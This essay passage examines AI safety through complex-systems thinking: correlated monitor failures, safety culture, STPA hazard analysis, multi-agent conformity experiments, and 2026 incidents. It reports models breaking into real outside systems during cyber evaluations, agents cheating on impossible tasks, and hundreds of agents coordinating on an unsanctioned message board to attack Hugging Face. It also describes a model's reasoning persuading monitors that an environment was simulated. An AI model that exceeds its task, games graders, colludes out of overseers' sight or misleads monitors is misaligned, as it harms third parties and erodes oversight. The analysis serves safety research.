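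The advice to keep AI systems diverse is harder to assess. Companies deploy huge numbers of copies of the same model, and if that model has a harmful goal, no copy will stop the others. Different models could check each other, provided they fail in different ways. Suppose three monitors each miss one bad action in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same bad action one time in a thousand. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they share, all three miss the same bad action at least one time in twenty. Models from different companies could share such flaws. Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment in models from the GPT, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, so buying monitors from different companies may add less safety than it seems to.

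Diversity can also do harm. Steinhardt notes, citing Hendrycks, that if AI systems have different goals, economic competition and selection may produce worse behaviour in the whole population than any one system would show. But this danger comes from rival goals, whereas checks work better when systems differ in design and training data, because they are then less likely to share blind spots. In principle, a developer could give several differently built monitors the same job, although keeping their goals the same while everything else differs would itself be an alignment problem.

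Steinhardt's bluntest suggestion is to avoid building certain systems at all. Synthetic biologists accept that some organisms, such as engineered viruses, are too dangerous to make without a strong justification and safeguards, and in 2023 he saw no such culture in machine learning. This recommendation depends least on viewing neural networks as complex adaptive systems. Someone who thinks a neural network is merely complicated can still decline to build one that copies itself, because even a well-understood system can be dangerous.

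## AI development and its institutions as a complex system

Researchers, managers, investors and regulators, unlike artificial neurons, adjust to their surroundings in ways that serve them. If one laboratory releases a model early, its rivals may hurry their own releases, and if a regulator sets a test, companies may train their models to pass it. So it is fairly safe to call AI development as a whole a complex adaptive system, though it is less clear that doing so helps prevent accidents.

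Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, that AI development and its institutions behave as a complex system. In his later textbook, Hendrycks warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects.

### Accidents without a single cause

Accident investigators used to trace a chain of events back to a root cause, such as a cracked valve. Hendrycks and Woodside write that many industries have given up this method. Suppose the valve cracked because a manager had postponed its inspection when the plant fell behind schedule, and the operator ignored the alarm because it had gone off falsely all month. Replacing the valve would not fix the schedule pressure, the postponed inspections or the false alarms.

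Hendrycks and Woodside call such conditions contributing factors. Such a factor makes a bad outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, and often nobody can show that it mattered in a particular case. For example, smoking causes cancer, but a doctor can't prove that it caused one patient's cancer. For AI, their list includes pressure to deliver quickly, competition from firms with lower standards, the size of a safety team and its share of the computing power, and retaliation against whistleblowers. It also includes alarm fatigue, in which people stop heeding warnings after too many false ones.

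On this view, work on incentives, norms and institutions is as much a part of safety research as work on new training methods. Hendrycks and Woodside complain that researchers often demand a short causal story linking a project to a reduction in risk, which rules out most work of this kind. They accept that indirect work can drift away from its goal, especially if the people doing it never cared much about that goal.

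Hendrycks and Woodside put the most emphasis on safety culture, the general attitude towards safety in an organisation or field. They quote Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised many industries on dangerous technologies and considers safety culture the most important factor to fix. In a good safety culture, people look for possible failures before they happen and distrust simple explanations of past ones. They watch operations closely and pass on bad news outside the fixed reporting lines. In 2022 many machine-learning researchers still dismissed talk of safety, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field needed well-defined problems, funding and prizes before anyone could make safety a norm.

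Hendrycks and Woodside rely on indirect evidence, drawing on factors that have mattered in other high-risk industries. Statisticians could show that smoking is dangerous by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, but no one can compare many worlds where AI caused a catastrophe with many where it didn't. The analogy with these industries is closer than the one between a neural network and a city's traffic, because an AI company, like an airline, is an organisation of people with deadlines.

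### The case for a varied research portfolio

Hendrycks and Woodside apply the same reasoning to the research community. They think AI safety researchers spent far too much of their effort on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and neglected the rest of deep learning until late. If the field had divided its effort among more areas, it would have lost less when reinforcement learning turned out to be only one of several important ones.

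One of their reasons is that the factors behind safety may multiply. Suppose a good outcome requires a technical solution, adoption by the leading laboratory and adoption by its rivals, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, each given the ones before it. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.081. Making the technical solution certain raises this only to 0.09, while raising the last probability to 0.2 doubles it to 0.162. A field that works only on "the most important problem" may be improving a factor that is already high.

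They also compare research to investment, where a sensible investor holds many assets. One commenter on the post called the analogy mistaken because investors accept lower expected returns to reduce variance, while safety researchers want the largest expected reduction in risk and have no separate reason to avoid variance. The commenter added that alignment work may reduce risk only once it is fully mature, in which case it could be right to concentrate on the path most likely to succeed.

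The disagreement depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches is right, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If a share s of all researchers works on the right approach, suppose the chance of success is √s, so that the first researchers add the most. Putting everyone on the first approach then succeeds 60% of the time, while an even split succeeds 71% of the time, so diversification is better even if variance doesn't matter. If the chance is s² instead, so that an approach pays off only when it is nearly complete, the even split succeeds only 25% of the time. Hendrycks and Woodside don't show which curve describes alignment research. Their advice is safest for small fields, where a few more people on a neglected approach can also find out whether it is worth pursuing.

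### Hazard analysis as a problem of control

Leveson has turned the idea of accidents without a single cause into an engineering method. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, and this can occur even if every part works as its designer intended. Engineers use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a procedure based on this model, to identify in advance how such accidents could happen.

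Train doors are a simple example. The analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as an injured passenger. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough, such as a door being open while the train moves. They reverse each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the doors must stay shut while the train moves.

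The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The driver commands a door controller, the door controller commands the doors, and a sensor reports the train's speed. Each controller acts on its own picture of the system, called its process model, and only feedback keeps that picture accurate.

The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. A controller can give a command that causes a hazard, fail to give one that is needed, give one too early or too late, or apply one for too long or too short a time. For example, opening the doors while travelling at full speed and failing to open them in a fire are both unsafe control actions.

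Finally, the analysts look for why a controller might do such a thing. Suppose the speed sensor counts wheel turns, and the wheels lock and slide on an icy rail. The sensor correctly reports that the wheels have stopped, the controller correctly responds by unlocking the doors, and a passenger falls out of the moving train. Testing the sensor and the controller separately would have found nothing wrong.

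### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, developers set it exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic ran some of these exercises in environments built by a partner company, Irregular, and told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments did have internet access. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

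The first two steps of STPA are easy to apply here. The loss is harm to people and organisations outside the test. The hazard is that a model told to attack, running without its usual safeguards, can reach real systems. The constraints are that nobody may start an exercise before checking that the environment is sealed, and that somebody must stop the run before it does damage if the environment turns out not to be sealed.

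Several controllers shared responsibility for the exercises. Anthropic chose the partner and wrote the model's instructions, the partner set up the environment, and the environment was supposed to limit what the model could reach. Logs and transcripts were the main feedback. The first unsafe control action was starting the exercises while the environment was open. The second was stopping far too late, since Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

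Both companies were wrong about the environment, and no feedback corrected their error. Anthropic writes that checking internet access carefully beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The instructions also passed the error down the control structure to the models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) partly explains why the feedback was missing. In early April, the company had begun a large effort to strengthen its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. So although Anthropic was spending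 heavily on safety, it still had a gap where its responsibilities met another company's.

Pressure on staff may also have contributed, though less directly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives. The company suspects that such flaws, which can reward a model for cheating, partly explain why its models behaved recklessly in the exercises. If so, overwork in one department helped shape a model that then exploited an oversight in another. This is a hypothesis, but people looking for one root cause tend to miss this kind of path.

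The incidents had no single root cause. A sealed environment would have prevented them, as Anthropic itself believes, but a check before the start, a live monitor, or a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target could also have prevented them or limited the damage. The single-cause explanation also misled the company at first. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its models had tended to misread evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

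Pre-release testing had not revealed this. Anthropic had never given the models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The misconfiguration created that situation.

The missing feedback eventually came from outside both companies. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Those transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic now asks partners that test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state what is out of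 bounds and monitor runs live. An STPA diagram of the old arrangement would lack these feedback loops.

### What analysts found before the incidents

Such gaps are easy to diagram after an accident but harder to find beforehand. Analysts have begun to try, but the literature is still small.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system that might work against its developers. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He also observed that the leading AI companies all publish safety frameworks but did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

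In June 2026, a month before Anthropic's disclosure, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues published a broader attempt, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analysed a generic AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's own systems. They based the company on public documents and assumed it had sensible safeguards, including monitoring and human review of code.

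Carlucci and colleagues read the published rules as a description of a control structure and looked for what was missing. The rules covered monitoring and access at some length, but included little about who keeps the underlying policies up to date. The documents listed nobody as responsible for four important tasks, including reporting incidents and authorizing a pause in deployment. They listed a controller who could expand a deployment before an audit, but none who could shrink one. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have people in these roles whom the documents don't mention.

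They then used STPA to find ways a correct decision could come too late, such as a command to shut down an agent after it has already produced something dangerous. The warning may have been waiting in a queue, or the person who saw it may have needed someone else's approval. Nothing is broken in either case, but the control loop takes longer to respond than the agent takes to act.

Their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), addresses safeguards that erode even when they work as designed. Suppose a company grants a few exceptions to its access rules, switches off alerts that never find anything, and keeps the same number of reviewers while the agents write more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken the safeguards together, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Carlucci and colleagues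 also describe a loop in which people gradually come to judge an agent's work by its own earlier code and tests.

The paper says that evaluating the model alone would have revealed none of this. That is true but almost guaranteed, since a model has no reviewers or reporting lines. Whether the problems are real matters more, and the paper identifies possible problems without confirming any. The researchers had no operational data, and they acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn different diagrams and that they used language models to generate some of the possible problems.

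The Anthropic incidents provide a rough check of the paper's analysis. Late monitoring was a central weakness in both, and Anthropic's overloaded vetting of training environments resembles the drift the paper describes, though in a different department. But Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer's own organisation, which left out evaluations in a partner's environment. The accident happened at the edge of this boundary, and the method can only find hazards inside the boundary that analysts choose.

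### Fatal first failures and systems beyond human ability

Other industries became safe partly by learning from their accidents. A commenter on Hendrycks and Woodside's post objected that this may be impossible with AI, because the first failure of a misaligned superintelligence could leave no chance to try again.

Engineers can use STPA without waiting for an accident, even before they build anything. Smaller failures can also come before a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside write that failures are inevitable but catastrophes are not. The 2026 incidents harmed outside organisations but were not fatal, and they led to better monitoring.

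These replies don't fully answer the objection. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a warning is useful only if someone is looking for it, and a catastrophe may happen without a milder version first. There is also some tension within *Pragmatic AI Safety*. One of its lessons, taken from John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, is that people ordinarily can't predict a complex system's failures from its structure and mostly learn about them through experience and testing. If so, an analysis that starts from a diagram of the structure will miss some failures. Listing hazards in advance still helps, but the list may omit a fatal one.

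The same commenter doubted that methods developed for systems "built by humans for humans" would work on something more intelligent than people. A partial reply is that many of the hazards lie in human organisations. A missed inspection or an unclear chain of command is as dangerous around a very capable system as around a chemical plant, and probably more so.

But the doubt is well founded where the controlled system can influence the feedback. Carlucci and colleagues concede that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent that deliberately evades monitoring would violate this assumption. A milder version of this has already happened. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.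 Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight. A model that did try would presumably be more persuasive. An STPA diagram can show where people depend on a model's own account of itself, but making that account trustworthy is a problem for alignment research.

### Competition and priorities

Another complaint under the original post was that a company with a safety culture can lose to a rival without one, because the rival can spend more on capabilities. Anthropic says it has reassigned engineers and paused evaluations. If so, a company can slow some of its work for a time, but this doesn't show that it can keep doing so while others speed up. Anthropic also says that pacing the whole field requires coordination between industry and government, which makes part of the safety problem political.

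Another concern is that the approach gives no priorities. If everything contributes to accidents, a manager with ten engineers and a month available can't tell what to work on first. Carlucci and colleagues produced about 50 items from published documents alone and deliberately did not rank the hazards they found. They argue that a ranking requires data on how often things go wrong, and that without such data it would look more precise than it is.

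The structure gives some guidance even without these data. If factors multiply, working on the weakest one usually helps most, provided it isn't much harder to improve than the others. Anything that several safeguards depend on is also a sensible place to start. In the generic company, the people who set policies and permissions influence the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so a mistake there weakens all of them. By the same reasoning, checking the isolation before each run would have been an obvious priority for Anthropic, because the other defences were so thin.

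A proper ranking needs incident histories and figures on reviewers' workloads, which mostly stay inside the companies. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. A similar arrangement has begun at Anthropic. In October 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would see the company's internal systems much as its staff do. The first results show how little of this information may reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up the company's research, and was separate from the investigation of the incidents. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds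 that it could help other developers move faster.

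## How individually aligned agents can form a misaligned population

Developers usually test a model one copy at a time and release it if it does well enough. Customers, however, increasingly run many copies together that read and act on each other's messages. The tests are then informative only if good behaviour carries over from single agents to groups. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it sometimes doesn't, and in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents together attacked another company.

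### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated populations of agents that could each support one of two opinions. They used nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as open borders against closed borders, renewable energy against fossil fuels, and coffee against tea. A population typically had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, under random names and in random order. The agent then replied with the opinion it would support. The prompt didn't ask for agreement or reward it. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and wasn't shown its own current opinion.

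One number describes the state of such a group:

m = (N_A − N_B)/N

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of agents that support opinions A and B, and N is the size of the group. So m is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split.

One of the pairs was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved from an even split towards gender self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs moved towards it and others moved away from it. When 45 started with it, nearly every run ended with the group agreeing on biological sex classification. But Gemma groups returned to renewable energy, an opinion from another pair, from every starting point. Groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B returned to gender self-identification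 from every starting point.

### Why a group can stay on the wrong side

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent is to choose opinion A when the group is at m. One curve fitted almost all the models and opinion pairs:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so P runs from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a high β even a slim majority nearly determines its choice. The model's own bias is h, which is positive if the model favours A. Because the formula adds m and h, a bias of 0.2 has the same effect on the agent as a majority of 30 to 20.

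Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. It is also the logistic curve that statisticians fit to yes-or-no choices, so the good fit is less remarkable than the comparison with magnets suggests. But the formula reduces a model's behaviour in this setting to two numbers.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. If 47 of 50 agents support B, it chooses A about 6% of the time.

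A large group stops changing when the share of agents choosing A equals the share already supporting it. That share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

The left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is an S-curve whose slope is never more than β. If β is 1 or less, the two cross only once, and the group ends up leaning the same way as the model. If β is more than 1 and the bias is weak, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable states, one on each side, and the middle one is the threshold between them.

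A stronger bias shifts the S-curve until it only just touches the line on the wrong side. With any more bias, the wrong state no longer exists. At the point of contact the curve and the line have the same slope. The slope of the curve at a crossing is β(1 − m²), and setting this equal to 1 gives

|m| = √(1 − 1/β).

Solving the equilibrium equation for h gives h = (1/β)·arctanh(m) − m. Putting in the value of m at the point of contact, with the sign opposite to the bias, gives the boundary:

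|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

If the bias is weaker than this, a group can remain in a metastable state, which lasts a long time even though another state fits the group's bias better. A run of chance choices could eventually move a finite group out of this state, but the expected wait grows very quickly with group size.

At β = 2 the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.2, which is below the boundary, settles near m = 0.98 if it starts from an even split, with 99% of agents supporting A. The watershed is at about m = −0.43, so if 36 or more of 50 agents start with B, the group will probably move toward B instead. It then stays near m = −0.87, with about 47 of the 50 supporting B. A group with a bias of 0.3, which is above the boundary, drifts to A even if every agent starts with B.

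The example also shows that conformity can help. An agent facing an even split chooses A only 69% of the time, but if enough agents support A at the start, 99% support it once the group has settled. In that case, the group follows the model's bias toward A more reliably than a single agent does.

A stronger pull makes both effects larger. With β = 5 and h = 0.5, an agent facing an even split chooses A more than 99% of the time, and a developer who tested it under those conditions would think it almost perfectly reliable. But h is still below the boundary, which is about 0.61 at β = 5, so a group of these agents that starts with enough of them supporting B will keep favoring B, with about 99% of them supporting it.

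### How common the trap is

The metastable region contained more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair far on the wrong side, at |m| = 0.9. The boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed there from those whose groups recovered.

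These percentages measure the share of pairs for which a wrong state can last, not the share of groups that fall into one. The metastable region includes every pair on which a model with β above 1 has almost no preference, so the topics most exposed to the effect are those where the model's preference is weakest. These are not obviously the topics that matter most for safety.

Something also has to push the group onto the wrong side. In one experiment, researchers temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender pair, 35 of these agents shifted a group of 50 Gemma agents, and the group stayed in its new state after they were removed. On an energy pair, 225 of them had no lasting effect. For pairs deep in the metastable region, a much smaller temporary minority could shift the group, in some cases less than 10% of the group's size. The theory predicted the observed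 thresholds well on average.

The past influence thus persists in the list of current opinions, which each agent reads before it chooses, even though no agent can remember it. Such a shift might not need an attacker. If a company replaced the model behind its agents but left the old agents' posts in place, the new agents could inherit a majority that they would not have formed on their own.

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because the more capable models in their sample tended to follow the majority more closely. They compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, and the larger one usually had the higher β. But the difference was large in only one family, so this is weak evidence for a trend.

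### What "misaligned" means in the experiment

De Marzo and colleagues call a group collectively misaligned when interaction leads it away from the opinion it would settle on from an even split. The definition doesn't consider whether either opinion is harmful. If a model leans towards tea, a group of its copies that settles on coffee is misaligned. People disagree deeply about the gender pair, so neither outcome is the aligned one in the ordinary sense. If a model had a harmful bias, a group that settled on the opposite opinion would count as misaligned even though its opinion was better.

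Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, separates two meanings of misalignment that writers often conflate: behaviour that departs from a target specified in advance, and behaviour that turns out to have harmful results. He prefers the first, because almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. The definition in the opinion experiment is testable because its target is fixed in advance, but that target is the model's own habit, and no principal asked for it.

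The phrase "individually aligned" also overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers estimated each model's bias from its answers in the group setting and did not separately test whether the agents had good values. They found that a group can act against its members' leanings, but none of the 100 pairs tests whether a group can also overcome a strongly trained refusal, such as a refusal to help with a weapon.

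The design probably encouraged conformity. The prompt named two positions in a few words and offered no arguments, so the other agents' opinions were almost the only information an agent had. Five versions of the prompt gave the same S-shaped curve, but they differed only in their introductions and shared the same list of opinions and closing instruction. Even these small changes could move a particular pair across the boundary. An agent that saw its own earlier answer, or had to give reasons, might keep its opinion for longer.

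The models were also small or ran with little or no reasoning. The researchers switched reasoning off for the Qwen models and Gemini, and set it to the minimum for GPT-5 mini. With more reasoning, a model might discount the list because it contains no arguments, or follow it on the grounds that 49 other agents are unlikely to be wrong. That inference would be sensible if the 49 had judged independently, but here they had mostly copied each other.

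Finally, every agent saw every other agent. Each therefore responded only to the average opinion, so simple mathematics based on that average is enough to predict the group. In a real deployment, an agent may read only a few others. Pockets of disagreement could then survive, or a small cluster could tip when the whole group would not. Group size seems to matter less, since the curve had the same shape for groups of 20 to 500, although the bias tended to weaken as the groups grew.

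A follow-up, *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), studies a more practical task, in which agents sort simulated security alerts and some of them are committed to one position. It tries to forecast from ordinary interaction how far the committed agents will sway the rest. It also tests remedies, including having agents share their reasons, and finds that these help only under some conditions.

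There is another reason the opinion experiment does not prove that groups are unpredictable from their members. P(m) describes one agent's response to one list, so a researcher can measure it by questioning a single copy of the model with different lists, and then calculate what a group will do. The group's behaviour is therefore emergent only in a weak sense. The experiment shows that testing an agent alone is inadequate, but it also suggests that testing it with simulated peers can work rather well.

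### Conventions and the size of the group

Agents can converge on the same choice even when they interact only in pairs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and the prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger population. Nearly all the populations reached general agreement on one word, even though nobody asked the agents to do so.

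With two words and at most five remembered rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word given each memory and ran their simulations from this table. This took far less computation than calling the model at every step, and the results closely matched those from live models.

They tested eleven pairs of words on four models, with 24 agents and 1,000 runs for each combination. They call the outcome collective misalignment when interaction adds a bias that makes some conventions more likely than others that would serve equally well. In some cases the group exaggerated its members' initial preference, in others it favoured one word even though its members had no initial preference, and in others it settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. On the pair "her" and "his", the four models had nearly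 identical initial preferences, but populations of Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

If a population develops a bias that was absent from its agents' first choices, the bias has to come from how agents respond to what they remember. Suppose agents are equally likely to start with word A or word B. After a mismatch, the agent that said A switches to B 60% of the time, while the agent that said B switches to A only 40% of the time. Each mismatch then increases the number of agents using B by 0.2 on average. Testing only first choices would miss this bias, even though every agent has it.

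In the same example, the outcome also depends on the size of the group. In a small group, a lucky streak can establish A before the drift towards B has had much effect. In a large group, the luck averages out and the drift carries the group to B. Flint and colleagues found this pattern for GPT-4o on the pair "White" and "African", where single agents were neutral. The share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the populations grew.

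The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, Llama's initial preference was reversed only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested pairs of agents and found nothing wrong would have learned little about how a group of ten would behave. This is a more practical warning than the one from the opinion experiment because it applies to ordinary operation, without an attacker or a lopsided start.

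Still, only words were at stake in the game, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. Mixing models might reduce some of these biases, but De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models in their sample leaned the same way on most opinion pairs, so a mixed group may be less balanced than it looks.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order can also change what a group concludes. In a sequential debate, several models answer a question in turn, and each reads the earlier responses. Developers use such debates to get better answers than one model gives alone. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested ten pairings of a strong model with a weaker one, using two copies of the weaker model in each debate. They ran each pairing on 798 multiple-choice questions, once with the strong model first and once with it last. Each debate lasted four rounds, and they took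 the majority answer from the last round as the group's answer.

The strong model had less influence when it spoke last, and the group got fewer questions right. To measure influence, Xu and colleagues recorded what each model answered alone, then counted how often the group adopted each side's original answer when the two sides had disagreed. The models and the questions were the same in both conditions, so the speaking order must have caused the difference. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved the group's accuracy.

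The effect isn't universal. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a test of all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Speaking order clearly affected the attitudes that agents expressed about abortion (p = 0.00017), with similar effects for climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks, possibly because these agents had political roles to return to, whereas the models answering exam questions were free to adopt whatever answer they had just read.

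Going first can also be a disadvantage. In *CalBench* (2026), agents negotiate meeting times while trying to keep information private. First speakers scored 4.71 on a measure of unnecessary disclosure, compared with 3.78 for those who spoke later. Speaking order mainly affected privacy, not the quality of the schedules.

None of these results involves bad values. In Xu's debates, a group of honest models trying to answer correctly did worse than it could have because of a setting its designers may have chosen without much thought. Only the first speaker in the first round answers before reading anyone else's answer. A designer could have every model write down an answer before the debate starts, which would at least preserve the strong model's view.

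### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI were far more capable than those in the experiments, and they did real damage. The main public evidence about their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote after six days on OpenAI's premises.

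OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on exercises in attacking software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and use one specified weakness. But many of the exercises were impossible by mistake (about 30 to 40% of the targets, by the benchmark makers' estimate). Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

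The attack stemmed partly from the agents' false belief that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the answers to the exercises, but they didn't rely on it because of this belief. OpenAI was using no such grader, so they could have had full marks at once. An early agent passed the belief on to a newcomer, who then organised hundreds of agents around ways to fool the imaginary grader.

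METR found 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent's reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one other judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

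This resembles conformity in the opinion experiment, and interaction clearly mattered. Agents shared discoveries, took assignments from coordinators and divided up the work. Out of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with a single coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but gave the others useful information. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. (Whether such a group is itself an agent is a separate question.)

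A shared channel can turn a rare failure that a developer could tolerate in isolated agents into a common one, even if no agent's willingness to cheat has changed. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a dangerous shortcut. If the agents are isolated, about one run goes wrong on average. If they share a message board, one discovery is enough for all 1,200 to use the shortcut, and the chance that at least one agent finds it is about 70%.

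### Interaction or disposition

The case for individual dispositions is also strong. The agents that started the message board were already trying to cheat when they found each other, and METR's figures cover only agents that used the board, which are not a random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so their decisions to join were far from independent. If that model is disposed to join an attack under certain conditions, roughly 480 copies joining under those conditions is much closer to one observation than to 480.

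Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems during their own evaluations, without hundreds of peers to encourage them. Those cases differed in that the models had misread signs that the targets were real, but they show that a single agent with a task to finish and poor judgement about its limits can cause this kind of break-in.

Participation in the attack among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The agents may have been conforming, and joined because others were joining, or each may have been pursuing its own goal, and joined because the attack had suddenly become more promising. Participation would rise sharply at about the same moment in either case, so the timing doesn't settle which explanation is right.

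Researchers could separate these possible causes by giving copies of the same model the same impossible task and the same news of a breakthrough, and varying only how many peers appear to be joining. If participation hardly changed, conformity would not be the main cause. They could also have the simulated peers refuse, to test whether a majority that refuses restrains an agent as effectively as a majority that joins draws it in. METR could not run this experiment with the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

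The origins of the disposition are also unclear, and METR's investigation did not cover them. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May. If training rewarded agents that found such boards, interaction among agents during training helped create the disposition that later made their interaction dangerous.

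The transcripts METR had were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so the counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the accounts of motives.

On this evidence, the agents' individual dispositions best explain why so many were willing to take part, and their interaction best explains how far they got. There is little reason to think that these agents were well aligned to begin with, so the incident doesn't show that interaction made well-aligned agents misaligned. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, but many were looking for ways around this before they had exchanged any messages. In the terms of the opinion experiment, the impossible tasks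 may have biased the individual agents toward the wrong side from the start, in which case the group had no good default to abandon.

### From aligned individuals to aligned groups

Before the incident, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that aligned individuals do not guarantee an aligned group. In their view, whether agents stay aligned depends on their social setting, and pressure to conform or to follow a dominant agent can lead a group to irrational or unjust results. They draw on social psychology and economics and report no experiments of their own. The opinion experiment has since provided some evidence for their claim about conformity.

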